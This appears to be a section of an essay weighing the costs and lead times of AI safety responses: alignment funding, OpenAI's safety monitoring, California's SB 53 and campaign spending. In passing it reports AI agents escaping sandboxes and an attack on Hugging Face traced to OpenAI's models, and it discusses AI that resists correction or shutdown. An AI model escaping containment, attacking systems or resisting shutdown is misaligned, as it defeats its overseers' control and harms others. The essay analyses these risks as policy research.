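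Nielsen (2025) called alignment a kind of safety that the market supplies in *ASI existential risk*. Companies pay for it because it improves their products, but they have little reason to pay for protection against the dangerous technologies that powerful AI would help people invent. The companies' safeguards are also easy to remove. One group of researchers spent a few hundred dollars making an open model much more helpful with pandemic viruses.

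History supports much of this. RLHF made chatbots safer and easier to sell, and the fall in sandbox escapes will surely make businesses more willing to use Anthropic's agents. But if companies profit from such work, they would probably have paid for much of it without encouragement from people worried about catastrophe. In that case, an extra safety researcher speeds up AI development less than Nielsen's argument suggests, but also adds less safety.

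Some alignment work has little commercial value. A test for hidden reward-seeking doesn't bring in customers the way a better chatbot does, and may only give the developer a reason to delay. Anthropic put off training its next model for six weeks, partly to improve alignment, and Mathur reports that the company now checks whether significant new algorithms are safe and easy to monitor before using them in training. The delay is small compared with the years by which ChatGPT's success may have sped up the industry, but it shows that alignment standards can slow development as well as speed it up.

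Nielsen was "genuinely torn" about alignment work but did not conclude that people should stop doing it. Researchers learn most from practical work on real systems, where they can test their ideas, and humanity may have no chance of building safe systems without such work. The best course is probably to favour alignment work that companies would not do for profit.

### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, make a more general argument, which they offer as a puzzle. A climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not stop her falling, so it would be wrong to give it to her. The AI version has four premises:

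1. A safety failure will certainly happen.
2. The more powerful AI is at its first failure, the worse things can be expected to go.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide AI safety measures. Suppose the damage from a failure starts at D and doubles every year. If the chance of failure is 60% a year, the expected damage at the first failure is

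0.6 × D / (1 − 0.4 × 2) = 3D

Safety work that lowers the chance to 55% raises the expected damage to

0.55 × D / (1 − 0.45 × 2) = 5.5D

The result changes if safety keeps improving faster than danger grows. If the chance of failure starts at 1% and falls by two-thirds every year, the expected damage over all future years is only about 0.03D, and a failure will most likely never happen. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people can manage this, because safety depends on fallible programmers, regulators and devices, and near-perfect control gets increasingly hard to achieve, while causing damage takes no precision.

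They concede more value to measures that also reduce the damage from an accident. Handles fixed to the rock would help a climber get higher, but she could also grab them as she fell. Tight limits on an agent's permissions are similar because they make an accident both less likely and less damaging.

The argument also assumes that an early failure changes what happens later. An injured climber goes home, but AI companies carry on after a failure. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within two months of disclosing the attack on Hugging Face. If a small disaster does not prevent a large one, leaving out safety measures leads to both. Cappelen and colleagues reply that a small disaster might make people more careful, and that AI that seems safe attracts money, which brings the large disaster closer. OpenAI did tighten its monitoring after the attack, so early failures can teach people something, but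 a well-contained test can teach many of the same lessons without anyone getting hurt.

If the argument is sound, it also counts against some security measures. A regulator who blocks public releases while companies train more powerful models in private may only make the first failure worse. A halt to training avoids this problem because models stop becoming more powerful.

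## Costs and lead times

Halting training would be the most expensive security measure, because companies would lose whatever their next models would have earned. Milder security measures, alignment research and awareness campaigns all cost less. Donors fund most independent alignment research and awareness work. AI companies pay for most of the security around their own models, and part of that cost is lost sales, which don't appear in budgets.

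### Money and people for research

The Singularity Institute had a budget of $541,080 in 2009, and a thief took about $118,000 from it that year. In 2012, Muehlhauser wrote that a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year, several times the institute's 2009 budget.

FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, obtained funding commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

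The largest donor to AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $409 million in 2025 and projects about $1 billion for 2026. The bulletin's figures for all the funders it lists add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

These totals are rough. Some money appears twice because funders give to each other, and Coefficient's billion is for catastrophic risks in general. Many of the other figures are guesses. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated that Longview Philanthropy would give $350 million in 2026, a figure based mainly on doubling its growth over half a year. The estimate is now $200 million.

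The list doesn't separate theory from other safety work, but theory of the 2012 kind seems to get very little. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on AI systems that do not resist correction, including the shutdown problem Yudkowsky put to Steinhardt. It gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round and has paid another $75,000 in prizes. The total, $207,000, is less than half of what the whole institute had in 2009. Larger grants, such as Coefficient's $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up, may also pay for theory.

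In September 2025, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff in technical safety and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The technical group was growing by about 21% a year and the governance group by about 30%. If both rates continued, the governance group would overtake the technical group in early 2028. The count combines people who design security measures with people who campaign for them, so it can't show how many do each. The whole field is small compared with OpenAI, which alone had about 3,000 employees in 2025.

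### What security costs the companies

OpenAI has published an unusually clear price for one safeguard. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company estimates that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use to produce their output. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI will not charge customers for this and has not said how much of its computing it monitors. If the monitored work makes up a share m of all its computing, the total rises by

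0.2 × m

That is 5% if OpenAI monitors a quarter of its computing and 10% if it monitors half. Altman said in an August interview quoted by thezvi that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring.

OpenAI had previously made a similar promise to give its alignment team 20% of the company's computing power. Fortune (2024) reported that the team never got it and that executives turned down the team's requests. The monitoring is probably safer from such cuts because it is now mandatory, whereas research can be postponed.

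Going without monitoring also costs money. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing just to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said the repairs that followed brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Anthropic's response has mainly taken staff time. It is moving more than 100 extra employees to safety work, equal to about a sixth of the entire technical safety field as counted a year earlier. Mathur reports that Amodei thought the 18,000 security issues Anthropic fixed were typical of what AI tools were now finding across the industry. If each took an engineer half a day to fix, the total would be 9,000 working days, or about 40 years of one person's work. Claude may have done much of this work, in which case engineers spent less time on it.

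Lost sales may be the largest cost, and they are the hardest to estimate. Anthropic had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 but chose to keep testing it. About three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, waiting probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei had wanted to avoid starting a race, but one started anyway, and Anthropic's restraint may have delayed it by about three months.

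Later holds probably cost less relative to the company's size, because customers could fall back on its older models. Suppose a model brings in $20 million a day and its developer withdraws it for 19 days, as Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5. If 70% of customers switch to an older model at half the price, the company keeps 35% of the income and loses

$20 million × 19 × 0.65 = $247 million

These figures are invented, and they leave out customers who move to a rival and never return. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so customers who don't want to wait have an alternative. Eadicicco reports that Amodei has acknowledged "costly delays". But a company that had just raised $81 billion by selling shares could afford them more easily than the start-up of about 50 people that held back the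 first Claude.

### Compliance with the law

Reporting laws should be much cheaper than delays. Suppose a company needs 20 full-time staff to comply with California's SB 53, at $500,000 each per year including overheads. The annual cost would be $10 million, which is 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 2% for one that takes in $500 million. The law's heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so small companies avoid most of this cost.

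Large developers were already writing safety frameworks, so the extra cost comes from the work the law adds, such as Anthropic's separate framework for California. Letting evaluators work inside a company costs more, and thezvi calls it "expensive and annoying".

Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can be used to help build the next one. This would probably cost a leading company far more than all its paperwork.

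### What other people pay

Holding back a model also harms people who would have benefited from it. If a new model would help doctors save 10,000 lives a year, a six-week delay would lead to about 1,150 more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than one in seven million.

That calculation is too weak a test, because almost any delay would pass it. Karnofsky rejected the same kind of argument in 2012 from people who said that even a tiny chance of the institute being right was reason enough to fund it. Justifying a delay requires a plausible account of what people will do with the time, such as installing monitoring, as OpenAI did while its training was paused.

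Stopping a launch also keeps the model from defenders. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers the need for defences against other AI systems the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). His argument supports early access for defenders more than a general release, which would also give attackers the model.

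Restrictions also give power to whoever controls access, and of their drawbacks this is the hardest to put in dollars. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei's November essay discusses aligning AI at length but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also thinks that rules only large companies can afford to follow will protect those companies from competition. The June export order makes his objection about officials hard to dismiss. His objection about competition is weaker against SB 53, which spares small developers, than against a licensing system.

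Safety funding is also concentrated. Coefficient accounts for more than half of the money Manifund expects in 2026, and most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient tries to avoid profiting from the policies it supports by giving away its shares in the AI companies it invests in, by default to a malaria charity. But researchers whose ideas Coefficient dislikes have few other places to apply for funding.

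### What campaigns cost

Groups that wanted stricter AI rules spent $44.4 million on the 2026 midterms, about 2% of all the AI safety giving Manifund expected that year. The largest known contribution is Anthropic's $40 million gift to Public First Action, which means a good part of the campaigners' money comes from one AI company.

The effect of the spending is hard to estimate because Democrats were winning almost everywhere. The cost per expected strong federal law was $444 million if the spending raised the chance of one by 10 percentage points, and $4.4 billion if it raised the chance by only one point. The election results are compatible with either figure. SB 53 probably cost much less, since its supporters mainly had to persuade one legislature and one governor.

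Some donors have moved towards this kind of work. In 2011 Tallinn ranked practical safety techniques above awareness. He now includes speed limits, liability laws and off-switches among the priorities of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he finances. The fund refuses to recommend grants for work likely to inflame and coarsen public debate about AI, so campaigners who think that only public anger will move politicians will have to find other donors.

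### From first proposal to use

California needed two attempts to enact its law. Senator Scott Wiener introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. That June, a group of experts Newsom had convened published a report setting out the "trust but verify" approach. Newsom signed SB 53 in September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

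The successful bill took a year, but the whole effort took almost 23 months. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues were still advising California on how detailed companies' frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move very slowly compared with AI. Within four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A law that takes two years to pass may therefore address models that nobody uses any more. Governments are much faster when they already have the power to act. The Commerce Department, for example, shut off Fable 5 within hours. This is a good reason to create such powers before anyone needs them.

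OpenAI expanded its monitoring within weeks of tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own models on 20 July 2026. On 7 August, after deciding that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber abilities, the company required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Its wider rule on monitoring training and tests was in force by 18 August. By 18 November, monitoring covered most internal and external use, including all internal use with tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

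OpenAI's system took about four months to spread through the company. OpenAI already had an earlier version to build on, and an embarrassing accident had focused its attention. A company that has to invent a safeguard before anything has gone wrong will probably take longer.

Karnofsky (2024) wrote in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that mature research on AI risk "could easily take decades". He recommended starting with rough safety policies and improving them while using them, as companies do with their products. OpenAI's monitoring is a good example. But this approach also lets companies weaken their policies, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

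Corrigibility theory has been much slower. Yudkowsky described the shutdown problem in the 2013 debate. In 2015 he, Soares and two colleagues published a formal treatment, in which they examined several designs and found none that met all their requirements. Eleven years later the Corrigibility Research Fund was still paying people to look for such a design, and leading developers do not build their models on any corrigibility theory.

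Experimental alignment research has a better record. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the modern form of RLHF in June 2017, and by January 2022, about four and a half years later, OpenAI had made models trained with it the default in its API. RLHF also made the product better, and companies may take longer to adopt a method that only makes a product safer.

### The responses side by side

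| Response | Who pays | How much | How soon it works | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | Mostly donors | $207,000 from one specialised fund in 2026, and probably several million dollars elsewhere | Not yet in use after 11 years, for corrigibility | Permanently, for systems that meet its assumptions |
| Security measures | Companies, customers and people who have to wait for a model | About 20% extra computing for monitoring, and possibly billions in lost sales from one hold | Hours for the export order, four months for OpenAI's monitoring, one to two years for SB 53 | 13 to 63 days for the dated holds of 2026, and as long as someone maintains them for monitoring and laws |
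| Awareness work | Donors, unions and Anthropic | $44.4 million on the midterms | Less than a day for one senator's change of mind, and years for most laws | Unknown for opinions, and until repeal for laws |

The dates, the election spending, the corrigibility grants and the lengths of the holds are data. The 20% figure is OpenAI's own estimate, and the billions in lost sales are TIME's judgement. "Several million dollars elsewhere" is a guess. The last column is also judgement, except for the lengths of the holds. Nobody has yet had a correct theory of safe goals, so nobody has been able to measure how long one lasts.

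Each row also combines cheap and expensive responses. Security measures, for example, include both a reporting rule, which costs a few salaries, and a halt to training, which could eliminate most of an industry's growth.

### The next dollar

The response that has achieved the most per dollar so far may not be the best use of extra money. Suppose companies have spent $1 billion on security and lowered the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, while donors have spent $10 million on alignment theory and lowered it by 0.05 points. Security has achieved twice as much per dollar. But if engineers have already fixed the worst vulnerabilities, another $10 million of security might lower the risk by only 0.02 points. If another $10 million of theory would lower it by 0.05 points again, the extra money should go to theory.

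The answer also depends on who is paying. OpenAI will pay for its own monitoring anyway, so a donor who funded it would mostly save OpenAI money. Donors can do more by funding security measures that no company has much reason to buy. One example is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between rival AI companies to look for security risks before models are released.

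The field may lack people more than money. By Manifund's figures, giving is set to roughly triple in a year, while the number of people was growing by 20–30%. In September 2026 Coefficient invited founders to start new safety organizations and offered the largest ones more than $200 million each. An able person who starts a useful organization would probably help more at the moment than another donor, whichever response the organization works on. However, the corrigibility fund rejected many applicants, which could mean either that it was short of money or that their proposals were weak.

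### When the danger arrives

The lead times matter most to someone who has a view about when dangerous systems will appear. Suppose a donor can spend the same sum in one of the following ways:

- A company safeguard is ready after four months. It lowers the risk by 2 percentage points at first, but loses half its effect every two years as models outgrow it.
- A campaign produces a law after two years, and the law lowers the risk by 1.5 points for as long as it is in force.
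- A line of theory is ready after ten years and then lowers the risk by 4 points.

The figures are invented, but the lead times for the safeguard and the law are close to those of OpenAI's monitoring and SB 53. The reduction in risk depends on when the dangerous system arrives:

| Dangerous system arrives after | Safeguard | Law | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.59 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 years | 0.56 | 1.5 | 0 |
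| 15 years | 0.01 | 1.5 | 4 |

Each option ranks first for one of the three dates. Few people are sure of the date, so a donor should weight each row by its probability. If a donor gives the three dates probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the safeguard scores highest with 0.97 points, compared with 0.80 for theory and 0.75 for the law. With 30%, 50% and 20%, the law ranks first, and with 20%, 30% and 50%, theory ranks first by a wide margin. Two donors who agree about how well every option works may therefore fund different ones because they assign different probabilities to the dates.

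The example also shows that theory can compete with the law even if it has a fairly small chance of being ready in time. In the first case, the donor puts that chance at one in five, and theory still comes out ahead because it would do much more than the law if it were ready.

The ten-year lead time for theory is the least certain of these figures. It comes from a period when people did nearly all the mathematics, and AI systems have since become very good at it. If AI cut the lead time to three years, theory would lower the risk from a system arriving in year four by 4 points, more than either alternative would. But AI is also speeding up its own development, so dangerous systems may arrive sooner too. Proving theorems faster also helps only once somebody has stated the right theorem. Corrigibility researchers have spent much of their time on that step, trying to define precisely an agent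 that accepts correction.
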